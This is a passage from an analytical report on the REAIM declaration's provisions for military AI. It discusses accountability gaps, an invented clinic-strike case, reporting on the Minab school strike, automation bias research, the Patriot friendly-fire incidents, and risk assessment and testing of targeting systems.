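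Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to remove this remainder with "blank check" responsibility. They agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in war, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous system does. This challenges the premise that holding commanders responsible for what they did not control is unfair, since someone who volunteered has less reason to complain. A general would certainly think carefully before signing. But promising to take the blame does not make a person guilty, and victims may feel that they have been given a scapegoat.

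State liability challenges Sparrow's first premise by holding a state, instead of a person, responsible for the deaths. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for the harm that autonomous weapons cause. This liability doesn't require a guilty mind, so it can apply even though the machine has none. Oimann objects that compensation is not punishment. She cites the philosopher John Danaher, who argues that people want to punish someone after a serious harm and that robots will leave them with no suitable person to punish. The strength of this objection depends on whether victims are *owed* punishment or merely want it. In practice, a payment from the treasury may also do little to make the next officer more careful.

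Other critics deny that it is always a moral problem when nobody is to blame for a death. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in Oimann's account, compare weapons to bridges. Society decides how strong a bridge must be, and engineers are responsible if they build a weaker one. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys a bridge that met the standard, perhaps nobody is to blame. This is another objection to Sparrow's first premise, and it is persuasive if someone sets the standard honestly. But people who cross a bridge have some say in how their government builds it, whereas in war the army that sets the acceptable error rate gains the benefit of the weapon while civilians on the other side bear most of the risk.

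Whether a gap remains after these replies depends largely on whether a state's liability is enough. Paragraph 10 names "States and individuals", which suggests that the drafters wanted both to be accountable, but it does not require an individual to be held accountable for every death.

### A strike on a clinic

An invented case shows how some of the four kinds of responsibility can apply without the others. A brigade commander in an endorsing state receives a recommendation from a decision-support system to strike an ammunition store. The building held ammunition three years ago, but a charity has since turned it into a clinic. The intelligence unit never updated the entry, and the screen does not show the age of the data. Nobody in the chain of command knows that the building is a clinic, and the commander approves the strike after two minutes. A missile hits the clinic and kills eleven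 people.

The state is the easiest party to identify, because the brigade belongs to its army and the strike is therefore the state's act. That alone does not establish a breach. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but an honest mistake after such checks is not unlawful. A recent satellite photograph would probably have shown the clinic. If the brigade could have obtained one in time, the state very likely broke the law and owes reparation.

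The commander believed that the building held ammunition, and so probably committed no war crime under the ICC's statute. A tribunal that accepts recklessness as a sufficient mental state would ask whether the commander realised that the data might be old and went ahead anyway. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, explains that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. One unchecked entry would be weak evidence. A national military court might still convict the commander, or the analyst who should have updated the entry, of neglecting a duty.

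Command responsibility hardly applies to this case. Under this doctrine, the general above the brigade commander answers only for crimes committed by subordinates, so the general is not liable if the brigade commander committed none. The "should have known" standard does not change this, because it lowers the knowledge required of a superior but still requires a subordinate's crime. A prosecutor also cannot treat the software as the brigade commander's criminal subordinate.

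Several people share the moral blame for the eleven deaths, but it is hard to divide because each did a little wrong, and nothing any of them did alone seems equal to the deaths. The commander could have asked how old the data were, the analyst could have updated the entry, and whoever approved the interface could have insisted that it show a date. The general may have demanded too many targets per day.

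This case is closer to what philosophers call the problem of many hands than to the gap that Matthias and Sparrow described, because the software did not learn anything or act on reasons of its own. It repeated an old entry. In the problem of many hands, a group is plainly responsible, but its responsibility does not divide neatly among the members. Oimann insists on keeping the two problems apart, since with many hands there is still a responsible agent, the group. The distinction matters in practice because good organisation and good records can do far more about many hands than about a machine whose behaviour nobody could have predicted.

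### What paragraphs 18 to 21 add

Paragraph 20 encourages clear chains of command and control, both for operations that use AI and for "relevant functions across the life cycles". The second phrase extends the chain beyond the battlefield. To follow it, the army in the clinic case would name one person responsible for keeping the target database current and another for approving the interface.

HCSS, the Hague research centre that serves as the Global Commission's secretariat, ran a workshop on this problem the day before the summit (HCSS, 2026). Participants applied a management tool called a RACI matrix to the life cycle of military AI. For each task, the matrix states who is *responsible* for doing it, who is *accountable* for the result, whom they must *consult* and whom they must *inform*. Participants looked in particular at how accountability shifts between actors from one stage to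 the next. In the clinic case, an intelligence unit might do the updating, with its head accountable, the developer consulted and the brigade informed of any delay.

Such charts were needed before AI. Oimann describes research by Merel Ekelhof on a manned F-16 attack with GPS-guided bombs, in which other staff plan the mission and validate the target before take-off. The pilot enters the coordinates, flies within range and releases the weapon when the computer indicates. An investigator who looked only at the pilot would miss most of the decisions behind the attack.

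Paragraph 19 covers procedures, namely doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement and the design of systems and interfaces. For example, a rule might forbid a strike on any building whose latest image is more than 30 days old unless someone obtains a new one, and the interface might show the date in red and block approval. According to the Asser Institute, targeting platforms already include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks, and failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. A rule of this kind gives a court or disciplinary board a definite standard to apply. An officer who overrides the red date also can no longer claim not to have known that the image was old.

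Paragraph 18 covers audit trails and documentation, including "mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned". In the clinic case, a useful audit trail would record the software version, the source and date of each piece of data, the on-screen warnings, the approving officer's name and the time taken. If three other brigades had already reported stale entries, those incident reports would have put their superiors on notice, which the Blaškić judgment requires for command responsibility. An army without a reporting system can avoid being put on notice in this way.

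Paragraph 20 also suggests digital forensics, meaning the recovery and analysis of data from computers after an event, and clear processes for after-action reviews and investigations. The national focal point in paragraph 21, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, would coordinate departments and help put responsible practices into effect. The post is not meant to absorb blame. The officer would not normally answer for the clinic strike, but could make sure that the air force learned of the army's database problem in time to avoid a similar strike.

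Suppose the army had all of this in place. The screen showed a date warning, the commander overrode it, and investigators have the logs.

| Kind of responsibility | What the measures can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether the brigade took feasible precautions | Whether the state admits the breach and pays |
| Individual criminal | Whether the commander saw the warning and who else knew of it | Whether overriding it shows intent, knowledge or only carelessness |
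| Command | Whether superiors had earlier reports and what they did about them | Liability still needs a crime by a subordinate |
| Moral | Who had which task and who could have prevented the strike | How much blame each person deserves |

The improvement is considerable. Dan Saxon, a legal scholar whom Oimann cites, has suggested that the recording systems on autonomous drones could make individual criminal responsibility easier to establish than it is today. Oimann replies that tracing the causes of a death does not settle who deserves blame for it. They can both be right. Most investigations of air strikes fail for lack of facts, long before they reach the philosophical question of blame. Logs supply facts, but they cannot determine whether two minutes was a reasonable time to spend on the decision.

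The original argument applies again if the data are current, the commander follows every procedure and obtains a second opinion, and the software still misreads the clinic for reasons that its developers cannot find. Complete records would then show that no individual was at fault. The state might not be liable either, if its forces took every feasible precaution. The measures in paragraphs 18 to 21 could prevent a repetition, but they would not make anyone answerable for the eleven deaths. To ensure that someone is answerable, an army would have to name an official who accepts responsibility for the system's errors before it enters service, much as Champagne and Tonkens propose. Paragraph 20 is broad enough to permit such an appointment, though the states do not ask for one.

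### The Minab school strike

A strike on a school in Iran closely resembles the clinic case and shows how much can depend on such records. On 28 February 2026, just over three weeks after the summit, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. The Asser Institute put the death toll at 175 or more, most of them children; other counts are lower. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, but by 2016 it was a school, separated from the base by a wall. The United States has not endorsed the declaration, so the case does not test whether endorsement works.

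Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which bears on state responsibility. Individual responsibility depends on who knew what, and accounts of that have changed. Early on, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggested that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site, but others missed the note because their computer systems did not share information. By July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings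 to check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about the old intelligence.

The legal difference between these accounts is large. Reviewers who saw no warning were at worst careless, whereas officials who dismissed repeated alerts may have been reckless. An intact log of the alerts, with the names of those who dismissed them, could help greatly in deciding between the accounts and might also clarify the role of AI. The Asser Institute thought in March that human error was the main cause. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, which reported that an unreleased Pentagon review names overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline gives AI more of the blame than the summary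 supports.

Records also do little for victims if the government withholds them. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would hold back its findings until after the November midterm elections, and the report is not known to have appeared since. Paragraphs 18 to 21 would not have required an endorsing state to release such findings. The states mention oversight in paragraph 18 without specifying who should carry it out, and they ask for investigation processes in paragraph 20 without asking anyone to publish the results.

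### Posts and records in endorsing states

Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers, one in each major defence organisation, come closest to the post in paragraph 21. Unlike a single national focal point, they share the work, and none clearly speaks for the whole government. This arrangement may be worse for coordination but better for accountability, since an officer inside an organisation knows its systems. No other endorsing state is known to have created such a post in response to the declaration.

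At the summit, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, Jeroen van der Vlugt, said that the rule that a human must trigger every weapon was already out of date, even for conventional systems. According to Ermert, he concluded that regulations must define responsibility across the entire chain of command and the whole life cycle. He is probably right about the rule, since a commander may activate a defensive system hours before it fires. But if the last human decision comes earlier, establishing responsibility has to depend more on the record of that decision.

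No endorsing state is known to have published an audit trail or an after-action review of a strike in which AI played a part. This is partly because a detailed log would show an enemy how the system chooses targets. A parliamentary committee could read one in private, but Malik and colleagues found obstacles there too. They examined whether six oversight bodies, including those of Britain and Germany, could receive a notice within 72 hours after the government authorises an autonomous cyber weapon. At most one could lawfully do so today, because the laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude particular operations still under way.

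The proposal by Malik and colleagues includes a safeguard that would also suit the clinic case. The committee should be able to question the technical staff who carried out the review, because a ministry can easily fabricate a written report. Several people would find it much harder to keep up a false account under repeated questioning, although the researchers admit that nobody has tested the idea on secret military operations.

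## Human judgement and operator training

In paragraph 12 of the declaration, the endorsing states emphasise that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Accountability alone does not ensure that judgement, because an officer can be fully accountable for a strike and still have approved it without thinking. The states add that the nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate given the operational context, the function performed, the system's technical characteristics and capabilities, human factors "such as training and fatigue", and the risks and benefits.

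The declaration's wording on supporting human judgement covers only decision-support systems. Its wording on human involvement is not limited to those systems, so a state could also apply it to autonomous weapons. No operative paragraph deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the wording on human involvement is the closest the declaration comes to guidance on how people should supervise them.

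The states list these factors without explaining whether each one calls for more or less human involvement. Sometimes this is obvious. If a ship's crew has forty seconds to stop a missile over open sea, with few civilians nearby, a navy may sensibly let the system fire while an officer watches. Staff planning to attack an apartment block tomorrow have time to check the target, and many lives are at risk, so people should review it closely.

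Suppose the planning staff has been awake for twenty hours. Their fatigue could be a reason to rely more on the software, bring in a fresh team or attack fewer targets. The list of factors permits all three. Only the principle that software should not replace judgement counts against relying more on the software.

### Four descriptions of the human role

Four phrases recur in debates about military AI, and people often use them as if they meant the same thing.

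| Phrase | Meaning | Would a two-second click of approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A person weighs the facts and the law, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive | Hardly ever |
| Human involvement | A person takes some part, at any stage from design to attack | Yes |
| Human in the loop | The system cannot act until a person approves | Yes |
| Meaningful human control | A person has the understanding, time and information to direct, limit or stop what the system does | No, on most definitions |

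An analyst who approves every recommendation without reading it is in the loop but exercises no judgement. Conversely, a commander can exercise judgement even if nobody approves the individual attacks, for example by allowing a weapon to attack only warships, inside a marked area, for one hour. The commander has thought about the attacks in advance and keeps some control over the result.

Pearson writes that IHL requires human judgement but that the practical definition of meaningful human control "remains politically contested". This may be why the drafters chose "judgement" and "involvement", which more governments can accept.

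Spain's chief of defence staff, Teodoro López Calderón, said when he opened the summit that AI must be "an enabler, not a substitute for human responsibility" (González, *Robles defends the military use of Artificial Intelligence with an "ethical component"*). This standard is weaker than the one in paragraph 12, because a state can hold an officer responsible for a two-second approval that involved no judgement.

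### The absence of "human control"

The declaration's operative paragraphs do not contain the phrase "human control". Paragraph 20 mentions "command and control", a standard military term for how a force directs its units. On its summit pages, Spain's Foreign Ministry did refer to human control. It wanted AI to develop while "always maintaining human responsibility and control", especially in decisions on the use of force. It also credited the Seoul Blueprint with maintaining "meaningful human control". This was a generous reading of the Blueprint's paragraph 9, which called for appropriate human involvement, with measures that relate to judgement and control over the use of force. The states left control out of the corresponding paragraph in A Coruña, and no public explanation for the change is known.

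The Dutch official Jeroen van der Vlugt said at the summit that the rule requiring a human to trigger a weapon was outdated, Ermert reported.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, takes the opposing view. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 (ICRC, 2026), its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". Six days earlier, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The endorsing states write in paragraph 1 that military AI can improve the protection of civilians, but ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) states that such technologies often increase the risks.

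Van der Vlugt and the ICRC disagree less than their words suggest. He denied that a person must trigger each weapon. The ICRC demands control, but the commander in the warship example may have that without approving each shot. It is harder to say whether limits on area, time and type of target are enough when nobody approves individual attacks. Van der Vlugt's remedy, clear responsibility along the chain of command, helps to establish who is to blame for a bad attack but does not prevent it.

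### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that people may do so "even in the face of contradictory evidence".

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice despite good reason to trust it.

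An invented example shows how approval can become a formality. An officer receives 120 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift, which leaves six minutes for each. In the first week the officer spends five minutes on the satellite images every time and finds that the software is right in 49 cases out of 50. The checks begin to seem like wasted effort, especially if superiors count strikes but not checks. By the third week the written procedure has not changed and the officer still gives the approvals, but opens the images only when something looks odd. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors often look plausible, so the dangerous recommendations are the ones that seem normal, which the officer no longer checks.

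Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Armies may still be better off with more accurate software, because fewer errors can get through overall. If a system is right 90% of the time and its user catches 70% of the errors, three errors in every hundred recommendations get through. If a system is right 98% of the time, only two get through, even if nobody checks.

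Time pressure makes checking harder still. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that many participants at the first UN exchange on military AI, in June 2026, warned that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed judgement. Software can also save time by doing the clerical work of targeting. Whether judgement benefits depends on whether commanders spend the saved time checking targets or striking more of them.

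### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

The best-known examples of decision-support systems in targeting come from two recent wars. Israel, the United States and Iran have not endorsed the declaration, so neither war shows whether endorsing states follow it. Many of the details come from anonymous officials or are disputed.

In Gaza, Israel's armed forces used two systems called Gospel and Lavender, which Kahn and colleagues describe as tools for generating targeting recommendations and searching large databases of suspected combatants. Early reporting suggested that operators had only seconds to decide whether to strike a target that Lavender had produced. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. They make this point in a footnote and treat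 the wider controversy as beyond their scope, so the matter remains unsettled.

The difference between these accounts matters for paragraph 12. If operators had only seconds, the software had in effect replaced their judgement. If commanders knowingly accepted a low level of confidence, they did exercise judgement, but only once for a whole class of targets. Better-trained operators would help in the first case, but in the second, the commanders who choose the threshold have the greatest need to understand the system.

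US forces used the Maven Smart System in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines computer vision and other machine learning with data from many sources. According to Semafor, staff plan strikes in the program by clicking, dragging and dropping, and finish in minutes what once took hours or days. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. How Maven did this is less clear, and in March Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said only that US forces were reportedly using it to help provide targeting information.

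Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people and performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This is much more efficient, but it means far fewer people have a chance to notice that a building has changed its use.

The strike on the school in Minab, described in the previous section, shows why that matters, although the Asser Institute, citing *The New York Times*, cautions that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's AI-powered decision support. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains the check that should have caught the error. When information from the Defense Intelligence Agency is old, officers should consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images and itself uses Maven.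 Reports attribute the apparently insufficient checking to the fast pace of the campaign's first phase.

### A worked example of base rates

Even an alert operator can misread the output of a good system. Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 objects in a city, of which 100 are military, and correctly classifies 95% of the military objects and 95% of the civilian ones.

| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
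|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 590 objects, but only 95 of them, or 16%, are military. The other 495 are false alarms, because there are 9,900 civilian objects and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them. An officer who hears "95% accurate" may assume that each flag has a 95% chance of being right. If that officer approves every flag, the force will attack more than five civilian objects for each military one.

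The base rate, which is the share of examined objects that are military, is 1% here. If it were 10%, 68% of the flags would be correct. If half the objects were military, as they might be around an armoured column in a desert, 95% of the flags would be correct. The same software therefore requires much more caution in a city than in that desert.

To use such output well, an operator needs a rough idea of the local base rate. The operator also needs separate error rates for military and civilian objects, measured in conditions like those in the field, because a single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate for one of the two.

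Knowing what kinds of mistakes the classifier makes also helps. If it tends to mistake water tankers for fuel trucks, most of the 495 false alarms may be water tankers, and an operator who knows this can discard many of them quickly.

Above all, the operator must know where any second opinion comes from, because a confirmation looks equally reassuring on a screen whether or not its source is independent. Suppose an equally accurate and wholly independent source examines the 590 flagged objects. It would confirm about 90 of the military ones and 25 of the civilian ones, so 78% of the confirmed targets would be military. If the second source instead draws on the same old database as the first, it will repeat the same mistakes and the figure will stay near 16%.

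All but five of the 9,410 objects that the classifier did not flag are civilian, so the operator can nearly always leave them alone. But those five may include a missile launcher, and a crew that waits for an alert before looking will miss it.

### Paragraph 13 and the Patriot shootdowns

This knowledge has to come from training, which paragraph 13 covers. In it, the states ask everyone to ensure that relevant personnel take an active part in developing and testing AI systems. They also want appropriate training for operators and "those in the chain of command", including a structured familiarisation phase before operational use, so that people understand a system's limitations as well as its capabilities.

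Soldiers who will use a system know things that its engineers may not, such as how often radios fail or how tired a crew is at four in the morning, and they can influence the design of its interface while changes are still easy to make. Commanders need training because they set the pace of work and decide how much confidence is enough. The familiarisation phase lets people make their first mistakes before lives are at risk.

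The paragraph does not mention automation bias. Under the older, American-led Political Declaration, by contrast, states should train personnel partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted by Kahn and colleagues). The omission matters because someone can know that a system has limitations and still stop checking its output.

The Patriot air-defence system shows the risk of training military crews to trust a machine. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors towards them. In semi-automatic mode a person must order each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft,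 killing three people in total. In the third, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

The best-documented case is the shooting down of a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading directly for the battery. The system sent an electronic challenge, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

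The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the faulty transponder and overly broad criteria for classifying missiles. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised against generic threats, with little emphasis on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

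US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This conclusion is compatible with the British findings, because the crew did what the Army had taught them to do.

The second shootdown, of a US Navy F-18, is more troubling for anyone who relies on a human in the loop, because it happened, Breaking Defense reports, after the Army had introduced safety measures to put people firmly in control. CSET adds that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified track. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, argues in a report published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew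 is in effect fully automated.

Missile attacks were far rarer than friendly flights, which made the crews' task harder. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days of combat brought nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. Even if Patriot had correctly recognised 99.9% of those sorties as friendly, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five.

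The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, nevertheless judged Patriot a "substantial success" because it shot down at least eight Iraqi missiles. MIT Technology Review quotes the board's view that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol. The Army had prepared its crews for that kind of war, but in this one the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

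Teaching crews to distrust the machine is not safe either. The US Navy's comparable system, Aegis, can also fire by itself, but according to CSET, the Navy assigns several sailors to identify each track and warns them that equipment may fail. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, already fighting Iranian vessels, reported a descending military one.

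Machine-learning systems are harder for crews to learn than Patriot or Aegis. Those two follow fixed rules, as ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. Machine-learning systems behave unpredictably in conditions that differ from their training data, so crews have to discover many of the systems' limits through practice rather than from a manual.

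### Experiments on knowledge and experience

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether knowledge of AI protects people from over-relying on it. About 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds, each with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was supposedly an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether its advice was correct.

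Reliance on AI rose and then fell as knowledge of AI increased. The estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. People who were better at the task also relied on AI less. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

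These results suggest that a short introductory course could move soldiers from knowing nothing about AI to knowing just enough to trust it too much. But the evidence is fairly thin. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these percentages do not measure automation bias directly. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the figure of 16% is based on few real experts.

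Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, adjusted for differences between the groups, was about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

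The cadets also paid more attention to whether a system had been well tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, whereas the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that future officers can adjust their trust to the evidence, which is encouraging for paragraph 13.

It is less clear that training explains the cadets' results. They were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they did much better than the public sample in the practice rounds (77% correct, against 52%). The public sample also dates from 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In the researchers' statistical model, being a cadet predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, but knowledge of AI did not. Military education, selection or motivation could explain that. A twelve-minute survey also cannot reproduce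 the fear and fatigue of a real attack.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably overstate aversion. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which participants were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

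*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The trial shows that such a course does not make people immune to bad AI advice. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

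Experience in the job itself seems to help more, though it has limits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 trainee radiologists, more advanced training greatly reduced automation bias, but the group was too small to measure the size of the reduction reliably.

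Such experiments may overstate the danger of automation bias among people doing their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four studies that did not find the bias used experts on suitable tasks. Soldiers who expect to live with the results of their decisions may therefore do better than the average volunteer. However, the Patriot crews also had a strong stake in their decisions, and they had only about a minute to act.

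### What a familiarisation phase should contain

In the radiology experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. An army will create the same trust in its crews if, during the familiarisation phase in paragraph 13, it demonstrates new software only on cases the software handles well.

A better course would include the system's errors, mixed in at a realistic rate and without warning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a similar idea, "reliance drills", which organisations can use to check whether staff depend too much on AI. For a targeting cell, instructors could slip 20 false recommendations into a week's exercise and count how many the officers reject. They should also count how many correct recommendations the officers reject, or the course may teach people to refuse everything. A ministry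 could use the results to test whether its software supports officers' judgement or has replaced it.

The exercise should reproduce the pace and fatigue of real operations, and commanders should take part. Crews would need to repeat it after any major software update, because their old habits may not suit the new version.

All of this takes time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient. An army that buys software to strike faster has the same motive to shorten the checks. Paragraph 13 leaves considerable room for this because the states do not specify the length or content of "appropriate" training, so a two-day course in which the software never fails could meet its wording.

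## Risk assessment, testing and legal review

Paragraphs 14, 15 and 16 of the REAIM declaration cover three checks on whether a system is fit for its job. In a risk assessment, officials ask what could go wrong. In testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), engineers check whether the system works as it should in its intended use. In a legal review, lawyers decide whether its use would be lawful.

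Suppose an army wants to buy software that spots armoured vehicles in drone video and sends their positions to an artillery battery, where an officer decides whether to fire.

| Check | Question | A possible finding about the drone software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (14) | What could go wrong? | It may mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, and a tired officer may not notice |
| TEVV (15) | Does it do what it should in its intended use? | It mistakes 1 tractor in 1,000 by day, but 1 in 20 at dusk |
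| Legal review (16) | Would its use be lawful? | Yes by day; at dusk, only if the officer confirms each target from a second source |

A system can pass one check and fail another. For example, a shell that spreads nerve gas might work in every trial and still be illegal. The checks also depend on one another. The testers would not have thought of tractors without the risk assessment, and the lawyers needed the testers' figures to set a condition for dusk.

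### Risk assessment

In paragraph 14, the endorsing states ask everyone to consider assessments of "specific legal, humanitarian and operational risks" before a force deploys an AI-enabled system. A legal risk is the chance that using the system breaks the law. A humanitarian risk is a danger to civilians, prisoners or the wounded, and it can exist even when the law is followed. For example, a lawful strike on a bridge may still cut a town off from its hospital. An operational risk is a threat to the mission or the force itself, such as jamming that disables the drones during a battle.

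The declaration contains no method for assessing risk. Assessors usually describe the intended use, list the ways it could fail, estimate how likely and how harmful each failure is, and add safeguards. Someone with authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) follows this pattern. Officials rate the "residual" risk, meaning the risk left if the safeguards work as intended. That is a large assumption when the main safeguard is an officer who is supposed to review each recommendation, because the officer may have stopped reading them.

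Paragraph 14 also mentions "unanticipated, emergent behaviours", which are things a system does that nobody programmed or foresaw. They can arise when a system keeps learning while in use, or when several systems interact. For example, one program might raise a base's alert level whenever it detects more drones in the air, while another sends up more drones whenever the alert level rises. Together they could bring forces on a quiet border to readiness for war overnight, even if each program had passed its own tests.

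Assessors can limit the damage from behaviours that nobody has foreseen. JSP 936 requires measures to bound a system's behaviour and suggests limits on place, time or function. If the drone software can report vehicles only inside a marked area and only for six hours, an unforeseen error can do less harm. Such limits work better for a weapon with a fixed task than for a planning assistant whose advice may affect an entire campaign.

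The states want risk assessments updated regularly as "systems, operational environments and threat landscapes evolve". A new software version is an obvious reason to reassess. An army can more easily miss changes in the environment or threat because the software stays the same, for example when a unit moves from open plains to a town or the enemy starts building plywood decoys. The paragraph does not say how often to update assessments or what a government should do if a new one is unfavourable.

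### The four parts of TEVV

The declaration does not define the four terms in TEVV, and engineers use them in slightly different ways. In common usage:

- *Testing* means running a system under known conditions and recording what it does.
- *Evaluation* means judging whether the results are good enough for the purpose.
- *Verification* means checking the system against its written requirements.
- *Validation* means checking that it meets its users' needs.

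JSP 936 sums up verification as "did we build it right" and validation as "did we build the right thing". The drone software would pass verification if it detected 95% of armoured vehicles from two kilometres away, as the contract requires. It would still fail validation if it also sent the battery the positions of the army's own tanks because nobody had written a requirement to tell them apart from the enemy's.

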